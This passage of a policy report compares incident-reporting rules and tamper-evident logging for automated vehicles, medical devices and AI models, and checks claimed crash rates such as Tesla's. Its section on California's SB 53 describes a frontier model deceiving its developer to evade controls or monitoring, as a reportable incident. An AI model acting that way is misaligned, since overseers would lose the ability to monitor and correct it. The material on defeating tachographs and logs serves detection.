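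Hospitals must also report any death that a device may have caused or contributed to, both to the FDA and to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device. The FDA therefore has a second source of reports on deaths that does not depend on the manufacturer's judgement. No vehicle regime described here puts a similar duty on the police or on hospitals that treat crash victims.

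In the EU, a manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The duty applies once the manufacturer has established that the device caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable possibility it did. EU countries must encourage doctors and patients to report suspected incidents, but the EU regulation does not require hospitals to report, as US law does.

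Manufacturers in the EU must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. Unusually, no single event triggers this duty. A manufacturer can meet it only if it has decided in advance how many incidents to expect, and the higher it sets that number, the harder an increase is to detect.

All these duties work better when a device breaks than when software misses something. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the intended dose, a nurse will probably suspect the pump. If software misses a tumour on a scan, neither the 15-day nor the 30-day deadline starts until somebody links the late diagnosis to that scan.

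### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts similar duties on providers (manufacturers) of high-risk AI systems, which include some software used in hiring, policing and access to public services. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened.

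The final deadline is again 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

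Under the Act, the provider must also inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Organisations that use a high-risk system and identify a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authority.

In the version lawmakers passed in 2024, the duties start in August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

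Articles 72 and 73 do not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to their own type-approval law. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The duties to monitor systems after sale and report incidents are in a different part of the Act, so the Commission does not have to copy them into vehicle law. The Act does cover medical devices, but their manufacturers report most harm under device law and only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

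A provider may also struggle to say which system an incident concerns. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of software that ranks emergency patients by priority. The provider retrains it overnight for about a month, while the hospital's engineers make changes the provider does not oversee. The provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If the software at one of them wrongly gives a patient low priority, the other eleven need to know whether their copies share the fault. Ferrario argues that the Act has no auditable test of its own for deciding when two copies count as the same system. A report that names only the product would be of limited use to those eleven.

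### General-purpose AI models

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A provider that signs the code has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as the theft of a model), 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

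California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such deception even if it harms nobody, so this duty is closer to near-miss reporting than most of the duties for vehicles and devices are.

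Only the developer is likely to see such deception, because a model that evades monitoring inside a company's own systems may leave traces only in that company's logs. When a driverless car drags a pedestrian, by contrast, there are witnesses. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, but they would seldom know about deception of this kind.

### The duties compared

The deadlines below run from notice or awareness unless otherwise noted. The American vehicle entry uses the June 2025 terms, and the EU vehicle entry uses the 2022 terms.

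| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Main content | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Critical and significant occurrences | Short-term and periodic reports | Approval authority | Occurrences and safety performance | Audit of safety management system |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Similar list, once a country adopts it | Depends on national law | National authority | Similar to Regulation 185 | Depends on national law |
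| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Collision with injury, airbag deployment or major damage; other listed problems | Without delay; one month; yearly | Approval and market surveillance authorities, Commission; yearly report to approval authority | Event and remedy; yearly evidence of safety | Audit of safety management system |
| UN Regulation 171 | Safety-critical occurrence with driver assistance | Without unnecessary delay; at least yearly | Approval authority | Basic facts, then cause; yearly data on use and safety | Audit of safety management system |
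| US crash-reporting order | Serious crash within 30 seconds of system use; lesser automated-driving crashes | Five days; monthly | NHTSA | Crash details, software version, written account | None required |
| US medical device rules | Possible link to death or serious injury; dangerous malfunction | 30 days; five working days if urgent | FDA | Device, patient, event and evaluation | FDA inspection, including complaint files |
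| EU medical device rules | Serious incident with a possible causal link; rising trend | 15, ten or two days | National authority | Incident, cause and corrective action | Audits by a notified body |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a likely causal link | 15, ten or two days | Market surveillance authority | Incident, followed by investigation and remedy | None for most listed uses |
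| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model | Two to 15 days | AI Office, national authorities | Harm, chain of events, response and root cause | None required for incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Date, short description, why it qualifies | None required |

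How soon an authority hears of a death depends on how quickly the manufacturer learns of it, as well as on the reporting deadline. An American carmaker has five days to report a death, and its vehicles may send it data within minutes. An American medical device manufacturer usually has 30 days, but it often has to wait for a hospital to connect the death with its product, which could easily take longer than 30 days.

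### Which regimes check the process, and which check the data

European vehicle law concentrates on the manufacturer's processes. The EU regulation and Regulation 171 both involve an audit of the manufacturer's safety management before approval, and according to UN News (2026), the systems audited under the new UN rules cover a driving system's full life cycle. None of these rules sets a minimum sample of raw records that someone outside the company must compare with its reports. An authority can ask for the data behind a report, but otherwise it sees only what the manufacturer wrote.

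The American crash-reporting order requires neither kind of check. NHTSA can investigate and demand documents, as it did from Tesla, but it uses those powers when something already looks wrong. Under the AI Act, most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance, including their procedures for reporting incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how far they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to have assessors check their incident reports.

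Medical device regulators come closest to checking the data. An FDA inspector visiting a manufacturer can sample its complaints and decide whether it failed to report any that it should have. In the EU, the testing organisations that certify devices, called notified bodies, audit manufacturers at least once a year. For implants and devices in the highest risk class, they also evaluate the manufacturer's periodic safety report. Software that reads scans is often in a lower class, where the manufacturer must make the report available to the notified body but the law does not require the same evaluation.

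An inspector who samples complaints can find events that the manufacturer misjudged or left out, which an audit of written procedures might well miss. But the inspector can sample only complaints that someone made, so this check misses cases like the cyclist who never called the manufacturer or the patient whose old scan nobody reopened.

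## Recording events so that the record can be trusted

An inspector can reopen a case only if its record still exists and nobody has altered it. An automated car may have two devices that make such records. One is the crash recorder (event data recorder), which many ordinary cars also carry. The other is the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which the new UN rules require.

### The crash recorder

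A crash recorder usually sits in the unit that fires the airbags. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data on speed, braking and the like, and saves them when it detects something like a crash. UN Regulation No. 160, which covers cars and vans, requires the recorder to save the data when the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, when an airbag deploys, or when a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, is activated. After an airbag deploys, the recorder locks the data so that later events cannot overwrite them.

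A cyclist is too light to change a car's speed by that much. If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the car slows by only about 2.4 km/h, even if it carries the cyclist along. It would have to be travelling at about 168 km/h to slow by 8 km/h. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of technical advice to the British government, therefore warn that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger a crash recorder.

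The UN group responsible for recorders is working on amendments that would capture more of these collisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it has also agreed that recorders should sample data ten times a second instead of twice, although industry objected to the burden. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres between samples at the old rate and 1.4 metres at the new one, which could help an investigator tell whether the car braked before or after the contact.

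Even a good crash record is hard to match to a crash. The rules published by the European Union exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time from the record. An investigator who removes the recording unit from a wrecked car knows where the data came from, but someone who receives only the file has to rely on the sender to identify its source.

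### The data storage system for automated driving

The DSSAD logs a short time-stamped entry whenever the driving system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safe stop. These entries can show whether the software or a person was driving. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, the DSSAD also saves a detailed series of measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. This series helps an investigator reconstruct how the software responded.

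Both UN texts require the detailed series to include visual images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. The drafts of early 2026 left that requirement unfinished, and the UN working party adopted the missing wording in May. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the data recording specifications among the parts of Regulation 185 that changed in the final June version.

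Fourteen seconds of images would settle many disputes about who hit whom, but might not be enough in a case like Cruise's, where the worst part came after the first impact and the company's own video ran for 45 seconds. If a car stops after a collision, waits ten seconds and then drives off with someone underneath, the images end before it moves, unless the movement triggers a second recording.

A busier car fills its memory for short entries sooner. In its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission recommended room for 2,500 time stamps, to correspond to six months of use. That is about 14 a day, which is plenty for a private car. A driverless taxi that makes 20 trips a day and logs an entry at the start and end of each would fill the memory in about 62 days. If new entries replace the oldest, the taxi's entries from 1 March would be gone by early May, before the cyclist's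 lawyer in the earlier example wrote on 20 May.

Adding triggers uses up memory too. Carmakers and suppliers told the UN group that some triggers used in heavy vehicles, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. They considered sudden deceleration too sensitive for storing detailed data over several months, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) reports. The industry has an interest in recording less, but the objection is reasonable, because a lorry in city traffic brakes hard fairly often and each false alarm takes up memory that may be needed to record a real collision.

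The same problem affects near misses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the proposal and an industry position paper on it. In the simplest case, time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 12 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 6 metres a second has two seconds left. A trigger at two seconds would catch more close calls than one at half a second, but also more ordinary driving. The UN group left near misses to the next phase of its work, saying it first needed to clarify the concepts and what recording near misses would contribute to safety.

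A severe crash can destroy the record. Chapman (2022) noted in *Minimum Dataset Specification*, a report for the British government on monitoring low-speed automated vehicles, that an extreme impact may damage the storage or the sensors that trigger it. Chapman wanted liability rules to allow for missing data. In February 2026 the UN group was still undecided on fire-resistant storage. Sending a copy off the vehicle soon after the event would help if the data link survives.

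### Who may read the data

Draft UN guidance would make data from a car's Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) available through an electronic interface that follows a public standard, wherever the manufacturer stores the data. The car's display should show when automation was switched on and off, but data protection rules would restrict access to the exact times, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

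Access to the recorded data has been a weak point for some time. In 2022 the carmakers' association OICA complained that the UN rules on automated lane keeping, which already required such a storage system, had no common provisions on data availability and retrieval. GlobalAutoRegs' *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) adds that some countries wanted the car to store its location as well. In October 2026 Britain still listed unspecified references on data retrievability among the problems in the new texts.

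Britain also pointed out that the texts do not provide for recording remote termination, in which someone outside the car disables its automated driving until further notice. An investigator might then see from the record that automation ended, but not that a person at a control centre had ended it.

The UN working party agreed in 2022 that the DSSAD's main purpose is to monitor safety and show when the system was in control, rather than to decide who is liable. In practice the two are difficult to separate. Chen and Hynd note that under British law a record showing the system in control would make the company behind the system liable, not the person on board. A manufacturer therefore has a financial interest in what the log shows, which is a good reason to make it hard to alter.

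### Making a change visible

EU rules require "adequate protection against manipulation" of the stored data, such as erasure. They give an anti-tampering design as an example but leave the choice of technique to the manufacturer. No technique can stop a determined person from destroying a memory chip, so engineers focus on ensuring that a later checker will notice any change or gap.

The simplest measure is to number the entries with a counter that only goes up. Anyone who finds entry 211 followed by entry 213 knows that one is missing. But a person who can delete an entry can usually renumber the rest, so the numbers also need to be protected against changes.

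Entries also need accurate timestamps that nobody can backdate. A car's clock drifts, and someone with access can set it back, so the recorder should compare it with an outside time source. Satellite time is convenient, but a transmitter can imitate the signal. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast authentication data that make such imitation harder.

A digital signature reveals changes to an entry's contents. The recorder keeps a secret number, the private key, in a chip designed never to release it, and uses the key to calculate a signature from the exact contents of the entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. If somebody changes "contact" to "no contact", the signature no longer matches the entry. Signing each entry separately does not protect the whole log, because somebody can delete an entry along with its signature and the remaining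 entries will still pass the check.

A hash chain ties the entries together by including in each new entry a fingerprint of the one before it. A hash function computes this fingerprint, a short string of fixed length, from a file of any size. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint is 32 bytes long. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

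### Removing one entry from a chain of four

The table shows an invented log from the evening when the automated car brushed the cyclist, this time with the contact detected. The fingerprints are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Time | Event | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:02 | Automation on | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 18:09 | Side sensor fault | 7c1e | b83a |
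| 3 | 18:14 | Contact detected | b83a | 20f6 |
| 4 | 18:21 | Automation off | 20f6 | e95d |

A checker recalculates the fingerprint of each entry and compares it with the one stored in the next entry. Suppose somebody has deleted entry 3. The checker calculates b83a from entry 2, but entry 4 contains 20f6, which matches nothing in the file. The numbering also jumps from 2 to 4. The checker cannot recover the missing entry, but knows that the car logged something between 18:09 and 18:21 that is no longer in the file.

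A more careful culprit would repair the chain by renumbering entry 4 as entry 3 and replacing 20f6 with b83a. This changes the last entry, so its signature fails unless the culprit can sign it again. A garage or a thief probably couldn't, but a manufacturer that controls the signing key could. It would then have three consistent entries and a new final fingerprint, say 5a72.

Somebody can delete entries from the end of the log without a key. If they delete entries 3 and 4, the first two still match, and the car seems to have recorded nothing after 18:09.

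To prevent this, the car must send its latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as the authority or an independent verifier. If that party received e95d on the evening of the crash, neither the three-entry log nor the two-entry log will match it. The outside party also records when the fingerprint arrived, which proves that the entries existed by then. It never has to see the entries. For the invented fleet of 20,000 vehicles, one daily fingerprint per vehicle adds up to 640 kilobytes a day, which is smaller than many phone photos.

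A log is protected only once its fingerprint reaches the outside party. If cars lodge their fingerprints at midnight, a manufacturer with the key has several hours to rewrite the record of what happened at 18:14. A car with a connection could shorten that time to seconds by lodging a fingerprint immediately after a collision. The outside party also needs a list of the cars that should be lodging fingerprints, because a manufacturer could otherwise hide a car's log by no longer lodging its fingerprints.

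### Proving which software made the record

The chip that holds the key signs whatever the car's software gives it. If the manufacturer installs software that leaves out light contacts, the chip will still produce a flawless chain, but those contacts will be missing from it. A checker therefore also wants to know which software was running when the car made the record.

Remote attestation lets a checker at a distance verify which software a device is running. When the device starts, a small program that nobody can change takes the fingerprint of the next program before letting it run. That program does the same for the one after it, until everything has loaded. A secure chip stores the fingerprints in memory that software can add to but cannot rewrite until the next restart. The checker sends the device a random number. The chip signs the number together with the stored fingerprints, and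 the checker compares them with the fingerprints of the software it expects. The random number prevents the device from replaying an old answer from when it was running different software.

All of this requires a device with a first program fixed at the factory, a chip that protects its own key, and a certificate from the chip's maker confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A manufacturer can't add this hardware to an old car with an over-the-air update. EU rules already provide for a similar check at roadworthiness tests, where an inspector should be able to verify the software's integrity through an electronic interface, as far as the vehicle's technology allows.

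Attestation shows what the device loaded, but not whether it works well. It can also miss an attack that alters a program in memory after the device starts. The checker needs a list of approved fingerprints for comparison, and that list depends on the software identification numbers and records that go with an approval.

Attestation could be more useful for AI models that run in a company's data centre than it is for cars, because customers and authorities have no device of their own to examine. Some processors used for AI can already attest to their own state and to the software around the model. The provider would still have to route every request through the attested machines, and an outsider would need a way to check that it did.

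### The digital tachograph

Since May 2006, new heavy lorries and coaches in the EU have had to carry digital tachographs. These keep digitally signed records of when a driver drives and rests, along with speed and distance, so that the police can enforce limits on driving hours. Drivers and haulage firms can earn more by exceeding the limits, so the designers had to assume that some users would cheat.

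A motion sensor on the gearbox sends pulses to a unit in the cab. A workshop pairs the two so that the unit can recognise its own sensor, and seals the connection. The driver inserts a personal card, which stores a copy of that driver's activity record. Workshops, police and haulage firms have their own types of card with different rights. The unit signs the data it releases, and the keys trace back to a European root authority run by the Commission's research centre. An independent laboratory evaluates the equipment's security before approval, and an approved workshop inspects each installation at least every two years.

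Some drivers got around this by placing a magnet against the sensor, which could make a moving lorry look stationary. The tachograph then recorded the drive as rest, with a valid signature. Other drivers used a colleague's card or installed electronics that altered the sensor's signal. The best-known methods falsified the measurement or the driver's identity without breaking the cryptography.

In 2009 the Commission published guidance for police and workshops on finding such devices, and the EU changed the specifications so that newer units compare the sensor's readings with an independent source of motion data. Since June 2019 new vehicles have needed a "smart" tachograph, which also records satellite positions at certain points. Roadside officers can query it by short-range radio while the lorry is moving and use the data to decide whether to stop it.

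The tachograph is an encouraging precedent for signed records, but the haulage firm it monitors did not build it, write its software or issue its keys. A car manufacturer under scrutiny for its driving system may have done all three for the DSSAD. An authority could narrow this difference by requiring a separately approved recorder with keys certified by a public body. Even then, the recorder would depend on the manufacturer's software for the signal that a collision had occurred.

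In San Francisco, the software in Cruise's car mistook the impact for a side collision, and a tamper-proof log would have preserved that mistake. People could see from the video that the classification was wrong. This is a strong argument for storing images and sensor data alongside the system's own conclusions, even though images raise most of the privacy concerns.

### Privacy

Fourteen seconds of video from a city street may show the faces of a dozen people who never agreed to be part of a car's monitoring. A log of trips shows where the car's owner sleeps and works, and perhaps which clinic the owner visits. Insurers, employers and divorce lawyers would have uses for that information.

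One reply is to keep detailed data only after a trigger, as the DSSAD does. This protects privacy on almost every journey, but a contact too light to set off the trigger leaves no pictures. Chapman noted that aircraft, ships and trains have to record continuously. Those records mostly concern professionals at work, whereas a private car records family life, so continuous recording is harder to justify in cars. A compromise would be to record continuously, delete the recordings after a few weeks, and allow access only when an event or a complaint gives a reason. The cyclist could then get the recording by complaining promptly.

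Another reply is to remove or blur the link to a person. For data that must not identify the vehicle, its user or its owner, the European Commission's 2022 rules replace the time stamp with the time between the crash recorder's trigger and the entry. An analyst can see that automation ended two seconds before the crash, but not on which day. That is enough to study how the system behaves but not to check whether the manufacturer reported a particular crash.

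Pseudonyms keep more of the record's value because they let a verifier follow one car through several events without knowing whose it is. The manufacturer replaces the vehicle's identity with a code, and a separate body keeps the list that links codes to vehicles. Pseudonyms give owners little protection if the data include locations, because the place where a car is parked every night more or less identifies its owner.

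This link matters even more for medical software, because a verifier cannot compare old scans with later diagnoses if the data are fully anonymous. A hospital can keep the list that matches names to codes and give the verifier only the codes, the scans, the program's output and the later diagnoses. Removing the name does not always hide the patient's identity, since a detailed head scan can show enough of the face for recognition software to match it with a photograph.

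Privacy law may also require a company to delete video, which seems to conflict with a chain that exposes every missing entry. Engineers can solve this by keeping the video outside the chain and putting only its fingerprint in the entry, calculated with random data so that nobody can guess the contents. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the video and the random data. The chain still matches, and a checker can see that a video existed and when the car recorded it. The company then has to show that it deleted the video on schedule rather than in response to a complaint.

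The authority can also send a verifier to watch recordings at the manufacturer's premises and take notes, but not copies. This limits leaks and protects trade secrets, but the manufacturer controls the room, the computers and the search tools, and its staff may choose what to show. The verifier should therefore pick the vehicles and dates in advance, and bring the fingerprints that those vehicles lodged at the time. The verifier can then recalculate the fingerprints on a computer that the manufacturer does not control, to confirm that the recordings shown are the ones the vehicles made.

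## Testing whether the reported counts and rates are right

The verifier can learn from a genuine recording what one car did, but not how many crashes left no recording or how many recordings the manufacturer filed as harmless. The invented manufacturer could produce 60 perfect recordings for its 60 reported crashes and still have missed 15 others. The verifier can look for missed crashes in records that other people keep and among the recordings that the manufacturer decided not to report.

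### Matching the manufacturer's list with outside records

Police, insurers, hospitals and complaints departments hold records of crashes that a car may have failed to detect. Perren and colleagues relied mainly on data from the vehicle but also wanted police reports, incident investigations and reports from the public. In Britain, two useful sources of this kind are the police database STATS19, which holds basic facts about many collisions, and a research programme called RAIDS, which holds much more detail about fewer collisions.

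To find crashes missing from the manufacturer's list, the verifier gives the police or an insurer the registration numbers of the approved vehicles and gets back the crashes they were in. For each crash, the verifier looks for an entry on the list with the same vehicle, date and place. If there is none, the verifier asks for the vehicle's log, because a police officer at the roadside seldom knows whether a person or the software was driving. If the software was driving and the crash meets the reporting threshold, the manufacturer should have listed it.

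Hospital records are harder to use because an emergency department may record that a cyclist bruised a wrist, but probably not which car was involved, so someone has to match the records by time and place alone. Complaints usually identify the car, but most people who have a minor scrape never complain.

Police records are also incomplete. In the notes to its safety figures, Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that 60 per cent of American crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of those with injuries are never reported to the police. Matching against police records therefore finds some of the missing crashes but not all.

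### Estimating the crashes on neither list

The overlap between two incomplete lists of crashes makes it possible to estimate the total, including crashes on neither list. Suppose the outside records for the invented fleet contain 50 reportable crashes, and 40 of those are also among the manufacturer's 60. The manufacturer knew about 40 of the 50, or 80 per cent. If it knew about the same share of all reportable crashes, its 60 are 80 per cent of the total, and the total is 75. In general, the estimate is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the overlap, which here is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

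Statisticians call this capture-recapture estimation because biologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

The two lists contain 70 different crashes, so the formula adds five that neither list includes. By this estimate, the manufacturer recorded 80 per cent of the crashes, and the crash rate is 0.25 per million kilometres instead of the reported 0.20. The estimate is imprecise because the lists are short, and a 95 per cent interval for the total runs from about 70 to 81 crashes.

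The estimate depends on accurate matching. If mistyped registration numbers hide five of the 40 matches, the formula gives 60 × 50 / 35, or about 86 crashes, and the manufacturer looks worse than it is.

More seriously, the formula assumes the two lists are independent. In practice, a severe crash sets off the car's recorder and brings the police, while a slight one may do neither. The table splits the same invented crashes by severity.

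| Crashes | Manufacturer's list | Outside records | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| Slight | 20 | 14 | 4 | 70 |
| All, without the split | 60 | 50 | 40 | 75 |

The manufacturer had every severe crash in the outside records but only four of the 14 slight ones. Estimating severe and slight crashes separately gives a total of 110 rather than 75, which lowers completeness to 55 per cent. A single estimate for all crashes is too low because most of the crashes found in both sets of records are severe, which obscures how many slight ones are missing. The estimate of 70 slight crashes is very rough, since it depends on four matches, but it would be enough reason for an authority to ask about the threshold for detecting a light contact.

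Someone involved in a crash, such as a cyclist, may also complain to both the manufacturer and the authority, which puts the crash on both lists even if the car never detected it. That increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. A verifier who wants to know how well the cars detect crashes should count only the crashes that the manufacturer found through its own vehicles.

The estimate can also be too high if the worst crashes are in the police records but missing from the manufacturer's list, because the two then overlap less. Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that a crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla's data, as had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The error matters less for deaths, because there are few enough for an authority to check one by one.

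With a third list, such as hospital records, statisticians can test for some of these dependencies and adjust for them. Adding lists doesn't help to count crashes that had no chance of appearing on any of them, such as one where the cyclist goes home with a sore wrist and tells nobody.

### Sampling the recordings marked non-reportable

Some crashes are missing from the reports because a reviewer wrongly marked their recordings as non-reportable. The verifier can find these errors by re-reviewing a random sample of the recordings marked non-reportable, preferably without seeing the first reviewer's reasons.

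If 1 per cent of the recordings in the pile are wrongly marked, a verifier who draws 299 recordings has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. Each draw has a 99 per cent chance of missing the mistakes, so the chance that n draws all miss them is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 draws. A verifier who finds no mistakes in 299 draws can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

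An error rate of 1 per cent could still be far too high. If the invented manufacturer has 10,000 recordings marked non-reportable, 1 per cent is 100 missed crashes, more than the 60 it reported. Suppose instead that these recordings include all 15 of its missing crashes, which makes the error rate 0.15 per cent. The verifier would have to draw about 1,800 recordings for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the crashes. At 45 seconds each, that is over 22 hours of viewing.

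It makes sense to check most heavily where mistakes are likely. If 12 of the 15 mistakes are among 500 recordings in which a person or a bicycle came within a metre of the car, drawing 120 of those 500 gives a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The verifier should still draw some of the other recordings, because it may be wrong about where the mistakes are, and a manufacturer that knows which recordings the verifier favours can be less careful with the rest.

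Finding a few mistakes in a sample gives only a rough estimate of the total. Three wrongly marked recordings in a sample of 300 would suggest about 100 among all 10,000, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 20 to 290. An authority could reasonably require the manufacturer to review all 10,000 again.

### Checking the distance and allowing for chance

A crash rate also requires a reliable figure for distance driven. Odometer readings from roadworthiness inspections are an easy way to check the manufacturer's total. To split that total between the software and human drivers, the verifier needs the log of when automation switched on and off. If a car's odometer has gone up by 15,000 kilometres but its logs account for only 13,000, the other 2,000 should be explained.

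NHTSA can't make this check, because it does not collect distances under its crash-reporting order. In the letter, Senator Markey's office asked NHTSA to collect them, along with the number of vehicles, the type of road and the method behind any company's public safety claims. NHTSA had described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. That description is fair, but companies publish comparisons anyway.

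Even with the right count and distance, chance affects the result. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. For 60 crashes, the 95 per cent interval is about 46 to 77, which for the invented fleet means a rate between 0.15 and 0.26 per million kilometres. This interval accounts for chance but not for missing crashes. Including the 15 missing crashes raises the count to 75 and the interval for the rate to between 0.20 and 0.31.

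An authority can learn very little from a small fleet's crash rate. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the EU's yearly limit for one driverless type, might have four crashes in 22.5 million kilometres. The 95 per cent interval for its rate would run from 0.05 to 0.46 crashes per million kilometres, so the true rate could be a quarter of the invented fleet's or more than double it.

The rule of three is a shortcut for counts of zero. If a fleet has no crashes over a given distance, the 95 per cent upper limit on its crash rate is about three divided by that distance, because a fleet that averages three crashes over that distance has only a 5 per cent chance of having none.

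Tesla published figures of this kind from the Netherlands for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. According to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Software Just Beat Human Drivers in the Netherlands* (2026), Teslas had no collisions in 16.6 million highway kilometres with the system on. Manually driven Teslas had 33 collisions in 158.7 million kilometres, or 0.21 per million. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the system at 0.18 per million, only slightly below the rate for manual driving. The result is mild evidence that the system did better on those highways, but it can't show by how much.

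By August, Tesla's Full Self-Driving had been in three highway collisions and nine others over roughly 102 million kilometres in five countries, according to Benzinga's *Tesla Touts Full Self-Driving as 4.1X Less Likely to Crash* (2026). With only 12 collisions, the reported ratio of 4.1 is consistent with a true ratio anywhere between about two and eight, allowing for chance alone.

### Choosing which human drivers to compare with

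"Safer than a human driver" can mean several things. Perren and colleagues describe three standards that Britain's law commissions consulted on: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In Great Britain in 2020, impairment and distraction contributed to 17 per cent of the collisions for which the police recorded causes. A system that is 10 per cent safer than the average driver could therefore fall short of the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules.

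An overall average can also hide differences in who gets hurt. The law commissions recommended that automated vehicles should not reduce the risk to people in cars while increasing it for pedestrians. An authority can check this only if it has separate rates for each group.

Perren and colleagues proposed that the manufacturer calculate its own indicators, and that the regulator collect the data on human driving and make the comparison. This division seems sensible, because the choice of comparison can change the result more than crashes missing from the data can. Tesla's American statistics are the best-documented example of this effect.

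### Tesla's claim to be ten times safer

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car using Full Self-Driving was ten times safer, and the chair of its board repeated the claim in November. Reuters (2026) examined the statistics behind the claim in May 2026, and ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers it consulted said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing. Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla employees who had labelled video from the cars. Some of them described drivers taking over at the last second when the system had not recognised a pedestrian.

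The largest error was comparing crashes of different severity. Tesla counted its own crashes if an airbag went off, but for other drivers it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many crashes require a tow without setting off an airbag, so this made other drivers look worse. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. Teslas using driver assistance then travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, not ten times. Two other researchers checked the calculation.

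Tesla defends the tow-away data as the closest federal match in severity to its own "major" collisions. It notes that about 72 per cent of crashes in the broader federal sample of police-reported crashes involved only property damage. That is a good reason not to use the broader sample, but Tesla could have used the crashes in the tow-away data in which airbags were recorded as having gone off. Tesla acknowledges that its estimate for the average American driver may be too high or too low. It considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas more direct, and says that comparison shows a clear benefit.

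The original claim also included data from Autopilot, an older Tesla system meant for highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla removed those data in November 2025 and lowered its claim to seven times. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), the new figure came from 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles, against one every 0.7 million for the American average. The new figure still compared crashes counted by airbag deployment with crashes counted by towing.

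The comparison had other flaws, so Benedetti did not conclude that the system was three times safer. One flaw is that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars from most manufacturers have features such as automatic emergency braking. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters.

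Tesla's own data suggest how much this matters. Its *Article 39*, a file of evidence for European regulators, includes crashes from 2025 in which North American owners were driving without Full Self-Driving. Older Teslas without active safety features had about 1.2 airbag crashes per million miles, and newer ones with those features had about 0.5, less than half the rate. The two groups have different models and owners, so the features may not explain the whole gap, but Full Self-Driving explains none of it because neither group was using it.

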